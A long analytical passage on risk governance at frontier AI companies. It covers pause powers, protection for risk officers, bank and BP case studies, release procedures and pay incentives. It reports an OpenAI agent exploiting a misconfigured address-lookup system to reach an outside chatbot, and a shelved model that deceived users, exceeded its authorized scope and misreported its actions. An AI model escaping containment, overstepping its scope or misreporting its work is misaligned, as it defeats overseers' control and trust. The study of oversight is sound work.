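Pausing a training run is often cheaper than it sounds. The company can usually resume from the last saved version, so most of the cost is idle chips. If a run uses 20,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a day's pause costs about $1 million. A company could let its chief risk officer pause runs for, say, three days a quarter without anyone's agreement, and require the chief executive's approval for anything longer. A released model is harder to stop because customers depend on it, so the company needs to decide in advance which services it would switch off and how fast.

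One reasonable objection to giving reviewers this power is that it could make product managers even readier to leave the risk to them. Reviewers may also stop work too often, since people will blame them for a disaster but not for a week's delay. A temporary stop deals with both problems fairly well, because it gives reviewers time to make their case and the risk owner must still defend the decision to go ahead.

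These powers are of little use to someone who expects to lose their job for using them. A policy against retaliation may not protect that person, because managers can abolish a post, reassign its duties or find another reason for dismissal. The fear of losing money can also deter people. Kahn reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements under which it could take back their vested shares if they criticised the company in public. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that it was changing the paperwork. But even an unenforced threat can keep people quiet, and some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their shares.

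The most useful protection is probably a rule that only the board can dismiss the chief risk officer or cut their pay, and that it must give written reasons. For more junior reviewers, an independent director could examine any dismissal that follows a safety dispute. Chan described a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. Such a review would not have settled it, but would have put the evidence before someone who wasn't involved. Protection should cover people who object, but not people who fail to act. After the Archegos loss, Credit Suisse removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recouped about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg. The people it dismissed included risk staff.

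### BP's Safety and Operational Risk function

BP gave a risk function several of these powers at once. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In September the company announced a Safety and Operational Risk function with authority to intervene in all its technical activities. The function would place its own experts in operating units, such as refineries and exploration projects, and audit whether those units followed common standards. Its head, Mark Bly, would report directly to the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley (Walter, 2010, *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division*). Bly had led BP's investigation of the accident. Oil & Gas Journal reported that BP would also review how it rewarded performance.

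The function was fully operational by the following June, with plans for more than 500 specialists. The managers of each business remained accountable for their operations. This arrangement resembles the mixture of central staff and embedded specialists that seems best for a large AI company, except that the specialists belonged to the central function. The function also audited standards it helped to enforce, which would be internal audit's job under the three lines model.

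According to PropertyCasualty360, Dudley said BP had shut down a production platform to repair its fire-water pumps, closed a producing field for work on its pipelines, and turned away drilling rigs that did not meet its standards. Each decision cost money, so they are better evidence of power than a written rule. But the examples come from BP itself and date from the first year or so after the disaster, when few managers would have wanted to be seen fighting a safety shutdown.

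The function did not keep its original position at the top. OE Digital's *BP in management shake-up* describes a later reorganisation in which Lamar McKay, the new deputy chief executive, took charge of safety and operational risk, along with strategy, technology and ethics. That probably put another manager between the function and the chief executive. London South East's *BP trims executive team in operational restructuring* summarises a further restructuring, in which BP named five central functions, none with safety in its title. The work may have continued inside the operating businesses, in which case BP kept the specialists but made them less independent.

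There seems to be no independent study of whether the function made BP safer. BP (2021) reported significantly fewer process safety events, such as leaks of hazardous material, in 2020 than in 2019, but did not attribute the fall to the function. BP's oil and gas production also fell by about 10% that year, mainly because it had sold assets, and a company with fewer facilities should have fewer leaks. Both years were also about a decade after the reform, so comparing them provides very weak evidence of its effect.

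### Evidence from 72 American banks

Banks provide better evidence, because there are many of them and they publish a lot. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together the 72 held 78% of the assets of the American banking system at the end of 2007. From their public filings, Ellul and Yerramilli built a Risk Management Index with six components:

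- whether the company has a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives
- that person's pay, excluding shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking or finance
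- whether that committee met more often during the year than the average for all the companies

They left out the risk officer's shares and options because someone with a lot of variable pay may not want to restrain the traders. Companies disclose only the five highest salaries, so when the risk officer's was not among them, the authors assumed it was just below the fifth. They combined the six components into a single score using principal component analysis, which chooses the weights so that the score captures as much of the variation among companies as possible.

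The components show that a company can have a chief risk officer without giving that person high rank or pay. In 2006, 96% of the companies had a chief risk officer or equivalent. That person was an executive officer in 57% of the companies and one of the five highest-paid executives in only 30%.

Tail risk is the average return on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days out of 250), with the sign reversed. It averaged 0.047, so the shares lost an average of 4.7% on those days. The results below are for a company that scores one standard deviation higher than another, a difference of about 0.28 on an index that averaged 0.6.

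| Years | Outcome | Difference with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Tail risk | 10.6% lower |
| 2007–2008 | Return on assets | 89% higher |
| 2007–2008 | Annual share return | 42% higher |
| 1995–2010 | Tail risk, comparing companies | 5.4% lower |
| 1995–2010 | Tail risk, comparing each company with itself | 13.2% lower |
| 1995–2010 | Return on assets | 15.8% higher |

For the crisis years, the authors used each company's average pre-crisis score, from 2005 and 2006. All the differences are relative to the average, and profits were so small in the crisis that 89% amounts to about half a percentage point of assets. Companies with higher scores also had fewer bad loans. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that result disappeared once the authors controlled more fully for company size.

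Over the longer period, the effect on tail risk is modest. An average loss of 4.7% on the worst days would become 4.4% or 4.1%. The raw correlation between the index and tail risk was close to zero because large banks tended to have both higher scores and riskier shares. The relationship appears only after adjusting for such differences. Outside the crisis, banks with higher scores did not have better share returns. Investors apparently valued strong controls only once they needed them, much as a product manager sees the value of reviewers only after a failure.

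A bank whose leaders dislike risk may both lend carefully and appoint a strong risk officer, who might then make no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this in companies that had high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998. These companies had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other companies did. Bias in the opposite direction is also possible, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire strong risk staff to handle them, which would hide some of the staff's benefit.

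Comparing each company with itself removes the effect of any habit that stays the same, and tail risk was still lower in years that followed a higher score. But a company that turned cautious might cut its risks and strengthen its controls together. To address this, the study predicted each company's score from the average amount by which other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Changes at those companies could lead a company to strengthen its own risk function without reflecting its own turn to caution. Higher predicted scores also went with lower tail risk, both in the crisis and from 2001 to 2010, though these results were statistically significant only at the 10% level. A further test, which allowed for each company's tail risk in the previous two years, gave a similar result.

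None of this is conclusive, because companies of similar size often share regulators and lines of business, so what a company's peers did may be connected to its risk in other ways. The authors think both explanations are partly true. They conclude only that changes in caution cannot account for the whole result, which seems fair.

The study also tried to separate the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with higher relative pay for the officer, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight. Neither measure alone reproduced all the results of the full index, which suggests that a company should not rely solely on a well-paid risk officer or an attentive board.

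Applying this to AI companies takes some caution, because share prices measure what investors lose and could miss most of the harm from a catastrophe. The study supports the view that powerful risk functions can restrain people inside a company, but it does not show that they protect outsiders.

### Scoring an AI company

The index can still be a starting point for judging an AI company. The table applies most of the bank index to the hypothetical company that wanted to release a model with possible uses in biological weapons, and adds four powers that the index does not measure. A row scores 0 if the company lacks the arrangement, 1 if the arrangement exists in writing but has failed or is untested, and 2 if it worked in practice during the past year.

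| Arrangement | What the company has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A chief risk officer covers all severe risks | He reviewed every major release | 2 |
| He is a full member of the executive team | He has the title, but the others set launch dates without him | 1 |
| His fixed pay matches that of the executives he challenges | He earns 60% as much as the head of product | 0 |
| An independent director on the risk committee knows the subject | A former head of computer security questioned two releases | 2 |
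| The committee meets before every major release | The rules require it, but it missed two of six | 1 |
| He gets raw results when the product team does | He did, for every test | 2 |
| He controls a fixed amount of computing power | The head of research cut it twice | 1 |
| He can halt a training run | He never has | 1 |
| Only the board can dismiss him | The chief executive can do it alone | 0 |

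The pay comparison for AI companies differs from the one for banks because some founders take almost no salary. Dividing a risk officer's pay by such a small number would make any risk officer look powerful.

The company scores 10 out of 18. Its rules include seven of the nine arrangements, but only three of those worked in practice. The total is useful mainly for comparing the company with itself a year later. There are too few frontier AI companies to work out weights as Ellul and Yerramilli did, and nobody knows how much an extra point would reduce the risk.

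The individual rows are more informative. This chief risk officer can halt a training run (second-to-last row), but that power is weaker because the chief executive can dismiss him for using it (last row). The board could change that with a single resolution, at almost no cost. It could then have him halt a small training run without warning, to see whether the engineers obey and how long it takes.

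## Running a release decision in which the answer can be no

Before a model moves on to further training, use by staff or release, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. The answer can be no only if the company decided beforehand which results would stop the model. Otherwise a bad result starts an argument about whether the test was fair, and when a launch date is approaching, that argument tends to end with the model being approved.

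### The steps of a sound decision

The order below matters because people find it hard to judge a threshold fairly once they know whether their model crosses it.

1. Executives and the risk function fix the thresholds: which test results call for which safeguards, and which would stop the release.
2. Testers find out the most the model can do in skilled hands.
3. They write up what the model can do and, separately, how well the safeguards hold.
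4. People from outside the project look for holes in the write-up.
5. The risk owner estimates the residual risk and lists what nobody knows.
6. Whoever has the authority decides, and records the reasons and any dissent in the dissenters' own words.
7. The same record sets conditions for reversing the decision, names the person watching for them and states how fast the company can withdraw the model.

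The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the first step, which is for companies to specify thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

For the second step, OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. It treats the result as a minimum for what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. A release decision that was right can therefore become wrong within months, which is why the seventh step is needed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not one that people have downloaded, so offering a model for download should require stronger evidence.

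Recording dissent takes almost no effort, and having to write an objection down gives the reviewer a reason to make it precise. The executive also has a reason to answer the objection if she knows it will appear beside her signature.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

The write-up can be a safety case, the kind of written argument that OpenAI wants for its training runs. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains how AI companies could too. Unlike a test report, which only lists what the testers found, a safety case has to argue from those findings to a conclusion, so a reader can see which part of the argument is weakest.

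OpenAI's framework lists three claims that could support the conclusion that criminals will not use a model to cause a severe harm. The first is that the model refuses to help them and withstands attempts to trick it. The second is that monitoring catches those who do get help before they have done much. The third is that criminals never get access, because the company checks who its users are. If the filter that blocks dangerous requests relies on the same software as the monitoring to recognise them, one trick may defeat both. A good safety case identifies that kind of dependence.

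A safety case also covers only one use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to a given context, so a case for giving a model to 50 vetted laboratories doesn't justify giving it to everyone.

A company needs a rule for who prevails when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. In the earlier example of a model that might help make a biological weapon, the trial with novices was inconclusive. Given that result, a company would have released the model if its rule was to release unless reviewers show danger, and held it back if its rule required the risk owner to show first that the model was safe enough.

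Putting the burden of proof on the product team also gives it a reason to fund good tests and start them early. If reviewers had to prove danger instead, the team would gain from every test that wasn't run. The team only has to show that the risk is within the agreed limit, because nobody can prove a model harmless. Holding back a useful model can also do harm, since a model that finds flaws in software can help the people who fix them. A company that finds the limit too strict can change it openly.

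OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in its September 2026 guidelines for training runs. It concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Safety cases have failed in aviation too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that work on the aircraft's safety case had become a box-ticking exercise, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. A product team writing about a model it wants to launch has an even stronger reason to assume the model is safe. The dissenting report that OpenAI's guidelines call for is a sensible remedy, provided its author has the time and data to write a good one.

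### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, issued a second version in April 2025, and was rewriting it in August 2026. The second version covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That threshold is far higher than the one in the company's governance framework, which is 50 deaths or $1 billion.

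OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route, and OpenAI promises safeguards even during development.

Every model within the framework's scope first goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming.

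Staff write a Safeguards Report that sets out the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk and any notable limitations of the information. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

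OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". This stops reviewers from blocking a release by never finishing their review, but it also lets an executive in a hurry go ahead without them. A fairer rule would give the group a deadline and forbid release until the group has answered or the deadline has passed.

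As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides whether to make them. This means only the board can stop an executive from changing a threshold they dislike.

One argument for this design is that one person is clearly answerable for the decision, whereas a committee with a veto can spread the blame until nobody feels responsible. But the group's power then depends on whether the chief executive listens and whether the board learns when he doesn't. The framework does not require the leadership to notify the board each time it rejects a recommendation, though this requirement would be easy to add.

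The 2025 revision also made the threshold for release harder to check. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The revision dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said played no part in its work. Safeguards must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This may better describe the judgement involved, but outsiders can no longer compare a model's risk rating with a fixed threshold.

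### Who can override whom at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer's duties included approving training and release decisions and telling the board about serious breaches of the policy. If the two decided to release a model, they first had to send the decision and the reports behind it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors. The board had to approve any changes to the policy.

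Anthropic's procedure was stronger on paper than OpenAI's, because the officer helped make the decision and the chief executive could not rewrite the rules alone. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer. A co-founder has the rank to resist a chief executive, and most chief risk officers do not. But someone who leads research belongs to the first line of the three lines model, and Kaplan would have been judging products from his own side of the company.

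Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company kept the officer but no longer promised to hold back a model unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The change leaves an officer who wants to block a release with a weaker rule to cite.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model. However, the framework doesn't name an individual who is accountable for the decision, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the people judging a safety case also want the launch.

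### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

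OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's filter mostly inconveniences honest users. The argument is fair when the two models are equally capable and equally easy to get.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, read the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises were fixed, and he warned of a race to the bottom. The last condition offers some protection against that by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but it also makes OpenAI's minimum depend on the rival's safeguards. If the least careful company has almost none, OpenAI could easily meet the condition, and every developer with a similar clause could weaken its safeguards at the same time.

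A second dangerous model can add to the risk from the first, because it may have different blind spots or cost less to use. The company that judges whether the conditions hold is also the one losing customers to the rival.

Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition because outsiders can check it. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore affect a decision without anyone invoking the clause or making a public acknowledgement.

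Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception, and Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on what others did. A company that wants such a clause could limit the damage by requiring a board vote, publishing the evidence about the rival, and letting the exception expire after three months unless the board renews it.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

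Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant share of the work with Astra were still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the Critical threshold.

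Under the framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not. In August it let some training and testing of Astra continue under the new security requirements.

This kept the promise only if those requirements count as the missing standard. If they do, OpenAI wrote the rules quickly and stopped whatever did not comply. But the company had set the threshold years earlier and left the safeguards for later, so it wrote the rules while a valuable model was waiting. Fixing rules in advance is supposed to prevent that situation.

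Anthropic had just said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

The next pause followed a containment failure. On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on a training task exploited a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a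 top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. By November it had a central control that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control helps only after someone gives the order, and it is unclear how much of the two and a half hours was spent deciding.

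On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

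This is the clearest refusal on the public record. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of how the model behaved, so it can refuse to release a finished model even when that means giving up a product.

OpenAI's pause is much weaker evidence of the reviewers' power. Nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether Jain had to persuade anyone, or whether Sam Altman had already decided. If everyone agreed, nobody used a veto. OpenAI also faced other pressures. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public weeks after its agents had broken into another firm.

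The public also sees only some of the cases. OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra after The Wall Street Journal reported it. A recommendation that the leadership rejected might never become public. Each year, OpenAI could publish how many times the group advised against a release or asked for more tests, how many times the leadership overruled it, and how many decisions the board reviewed. These figures would reveal no trade secrets and would tell readers more than another account of the procedure.

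Under the three-stage scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review is more unusual, and it is a good idea because staff use gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The model could therefore do serious damage before any customer uses it.

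According to 日本時事新聞, the board's committee oversees the decisions at each stage and the Safety Advisory Group "may" check them, which leaves it unclear which decisions go ahead without the group. Outside assessors could eventually answer such questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations the company has invited in, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found their access much narrower than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

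### Meta's automated reviews

OpenAI's reviews cover a few models a year. Meta changes its apps constantly, and for years its staff reviewed those changes for risks to privacy and to users. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements.

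Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still assess new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Former employees worried that products would launch faster with less scrutiny. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and cited the move to automated reviews.

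The two accounts are compatible if most changes are low-risk, and at a company of Meta's size they probably are. Automation suits frequent, familiar decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show up quickly. For example, software can consistently check whether a feature keeps location data longer than the rules allow. Automation is much less suited to rare or new dangers, because there are few past cases to learn from and a mistake may stay hidden until it does great harm.

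A lot depends on how the company sorts the cases. Suppose it makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 10 are seriously dangerous, and automation handles 9,000. If the questionnaire wrongly labels two of the dangerous ones as low-risk, they launch without human review. Auditors who recheck a random 5% of the automated decisions would have only about a 10% chance of finding either. Random audits are good for measuring common mistakes but will usually miss rare ones.

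The questionnaire also has a weakness that banks found in their second line: the reviewer sees only what the product team chooses to disclose. It is safer to sort changes by facts the team cannot misrepresent. For instance, any change that gives a model new tools, new data or a new group of users would automatically go to a person for review.

Automating a test is less risky than automating the decision. OpenAI's automated tests produce a report that people then judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety testing. Johannes Heidecke, then one of its safety leaders, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automated tests can run faster without losing anything, but the people reading the results still need time to investigate odd ones.

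### An example: three more weeks of tests

A hypothetical company has announced that its new coding agent will launch on 1 June. Months earlier, the board set a limit for cyberattacks. Testers must be 95% confident that each attempt by a skilled attacker to get past the safeguards has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

In the third week of May, the product team swaps in a newer version of the model because it writes better code. The earlier results no longer apply, so the testers start again at about 100 attempts a day. By 31 May they have made 1,000 attempts, and none has succeeded.

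A clean run of 1,000 attempts is too short to show that the chance of success is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, though the head of product thinks it is plenty. If the true chance were 3 in 1,000, such a run would still happen about one time in 20 (0.997^1000), so the testers can be 95% confident only that the chance is below 3 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean attempts, which will take another 20 days.

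The model may fail the test even if its true risk is within the limit. If each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, half the limit, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of the 3,000 attempts will succeed. A single success raises the total number of attempts needed to about 4,700. The product team should have been told this when the board set the limit. If it first hears this in June, it will think the reviewers are changing the standard.

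The head of product expects the launch to bring in $2 million a day, so a 20-day delay would cost at most $40 million. If there is a 2% chance that the remaining tests reveal a dangerous flaw, the delay is worth its cost if that flaw would do more than $2 billion of damage. The 2% is a guess, and most of the damage would fall on other people, so the company should not use this calculation in place of the limit.

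The chief risk officer recommends against a full launch. Doubling the number of testers would save ten days, but he cannot find enough skilled people. He suggests launching on 1 June without the tools that let the agent act on outside systems, if the product team can show that this version stays below the threshold. The full version would go only to 40 customers whose identity and security the company has checked, under a separate safety case.

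The chief executive agrees. The head of product dissents in writing because she expects to lose two large contracts. One of the testers dissents too. He points out that attackers share tricks, so a method that works once may work for thousands of people, and a low success rate per attempt would then mean little. The chief executive adds a condition for reversing the decision. If anyone reports a method that works repeatedly, the engineer on duty switches off the agent's tools within an hour, without asking permission.

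If the chief executive had wanted the full launch on 1 June, she would have had to ask the board to change the limit, and the board would have seen the chief risk officer's objection before deciding. For the next model, the company now waits to announce a date until the product team has frozen the model and the testers have then said how many days they need.

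## Paying and promoting people for careful work

In the coding agent example, the head of product objected to a delay because she expected to lose two large contracts. If her bonus depends on those contracts, waiting costs her money, while most of the benefit goes to people she will never meet. If the chief risk officer's bonus depends on them too, nobody in the discussion has a financial reason to wait.

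A company needs different pay rules for risk staff and for everyone else. It wants risk staff to make the same judgements however much a refusal would cost, and other staff to keep building things carefully. The table shows one reasonable set of choices.

| Choice | Risk staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or variable pay | Fixed, at the level of the engineers they review | Mostly fixed, with no bonus for meeting a launch date |
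| Who rates them | Senior risk staff; the board's risk committee rates the chief risk officer | Their managers, who also read a note from the risk function |
| Targets | Individual, for the quality of reviews | Shared by a team, for finishing safety work |
| Deferral and clawback | Only for falsifying or hiding results | Executives wait three years for part of their bonus |
| Promotion | The same ranks as in research, with no product managers on the panel | A well-founded cancellation counts as much as a launch |
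| Recognition | Their names on tests and reports | Public credit for delaying their own work |

### Risk staff

A product manager who rates a reviewer can punish her for an unwelcome finding without mentioning it. He can write that she is slow or hard to work with, and that may even be true. Other reviewers will notice what happened to her. Senior risk staff should therefore rate reviewers instead.

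Only product teams know certain things about reviewers, such as whether a reviewer understood the model and answered on time. The chief risk officer can ask them for these facts twice a year, after several reviews, so that a reviewer's single refusal doesn't dominate the answers.

Paying reviewers on a product's results creates pressure even if everyone means well. A reviewer with a $60,000 bonus for an on-time launch loses $60,000 by asking for three more weeks. Shares are a harder problem because AI companies often pay staff partly in them. If a reviewer holds $3 million in shares and a delay would lower the share price by 1%, the delay costs her $30,000. If going ahead carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless, that risk costs her $3,000 on average. The delay therefore costs her ten times as much as the risk, even if the catastrophe would kill thousands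 of people.

The company can instead pay risk staff in cash, matching the total pay of comparable engineers, and have those who already own shares sell them on a fixed schedule. Paying in cash is expensive for a young company, but a risk team of eight is a small part of the payroll. If the company paid risk staff less than engineers, the best of them would probably move to the teams they review. A reviewer who hopes for such a move also has a reason to review her future colleagues leniently, so the company could make her wait a year before joining a team she has reviewed.

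A company that pays reviewers a fixed salary still needs a way to tell which ones are good. Counting their objections would reward trivial objections, and counting their approvals would be worse. An experienced reviewer can instead reread a random sample of finished reviews and judge whether the reasoning was sound given what the original reviewer knew at the time.

Companies can supplement that judgement by scoring reviewers' forecasts. For example, before outside testers attack a new filter, each reviewer writes down the probability that the testers will get past it within a week. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the testers succeed and 0 if they fail, so lower scores are better. A reviewer who said 80% scores 0.04 if the testers succeed and 0.64 if they fail. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. After fifty or more forecasts,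 the company has some idea who is well informed, though skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to rare ones. Someone other than the reviewers should choose the questions, because reviewers would be tempted to pick easy ones.

### Experiments with finance professionals

The most direct evidence for fixed pay comes from finance. Sheedy, Zhang and Tam (2019), in *Incentives and culture in risk compliance*, ran an experiment with 269 finance professionals. Participants had an hour to analyse up to 60 possible investments with a calculator and decide which to make. A risk policy capped the loss they could risk on any one transaction. According to PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study*, 20 of the 60 investments exceeded the cap, so the policy ruled them out however profitable they might be. Participants knew the researchers would check 20% of their transactions and penalise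 any breach they found.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five imaginary workplaces. Some participants earned the profit they generated, minus penalties, and others got a fixed sum. The researchers also varied how they described colleagues. In the profit-focused version, quoted in The Conversation's *Why bankers so often fail to comply with policies and regulations*, the manager rarely mentions the risk policy, top performers get away with breaching it and risk managers have low status. In the risk-focused version, managers and co-workers put risk management first, while a neutral version emphasised neither profit nor risk management.

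Fixed pay raised the share of people who complied by as much as 25.1 percentage points compared with profit-linked pay, and participants got just as much done. A risk-focused workplace raised it by 16.3 points compared with a profit-focused one. No group had both fixed pay and risk-focused colleagues, so the experiment can't show whether combining them works better than either alone. Tam (2017), a thesis on the same experiment, found that pay affected compliance through people's impressions of how well others complied. That fits the researchers' view that staff treat a profit bonus as a sign of what the company really wants.

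The 20% checking rate helps explain why penalties may not be enough. Suppose an engineer gains $5,000 by skipping a test to meet a deadline, and an audit would catch her one time in five. A $10,000 penalty costs her $2,000 on average, so skipping the test still leaves her $3,000 ahead. The penalty would have to exceed $25,000 for her to lose money on average, and it is usually easier to remove the $5,000 gain than to impose a penalty that large.

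The finance industry and its regulators have proposed two compromises. A balanced scorecard combines profit with other measures in one bonus, and a compliance gateway pays the bonus only to people who pass a compliance check. *Scorecards, Rankings and Gateways* reports a second experiment, with 318 finance professionals, in which both arrangements led to significantly worse compliance than fixed pay. Either may still be better than a plain profit bonus. Some participants also saw how their performance compared with their peers'. This raised productivity, but people who sometimes broke the rules then broke them more often. An AI company that ranks its teams by how much they ship might get a similar result.

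An hour-long laboratory experiment can't show whether people on fixed pay would put in less effort over several years, or who would quit. The participants also had a clear rule to follow, whereas a risk reviewer at an AI company often has to judge ambiguous evidence. The findings probably apply best to clear requirements, such as running every test on a list.

### BP's bonuses before and after two disasters

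On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined how BP set bonuses, but had no mandate to find the cause of the explosion.

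BP gave its managers annual performance contracts. Before 2006, the contract of the executive in charge of refining and marketing had one safety measure, the rate of injuries that kept people off work. The Texas City manager's contract for 2005 set targets for recordable injuries, serious vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. Of these, only oil spills had even an arguable connection with explosions. All refinery workers could earn bonuses too, and the safety part depended mostly on injury rates. Some refineries also paid workers for keeping a maintenance shutdown on schedule, which the panel thought might well encourage them to take risks.

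BP had a sensible reason for the injury targets. In 2003, driving accounted for 70% of deaths among its employees and contractors, so safer driving would save lives. BP's injury rates were better than the industry average and still improving, but BP mistakenly took them as a sign of how well its refineries were preventing explosions.

Most injuries come from falls, slips and vehicles, while explosions come from things like corrosion, leaks and failed alarms. Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year, and driver training cuts them to 14. Meanwhile, managers postpone inspections, and the annual chance of an explosion rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If an explosion would injure 170 people, the average number of injuries from explosions rises from 0.17 to 0.85 a year. The expected total still falls, from about 20.2 to 14.9, but expected deaths from explosions rise fivefold. In 199 years out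 of 200 there is no explosion, so managers see only the 14 injuries and receive their bonuses.

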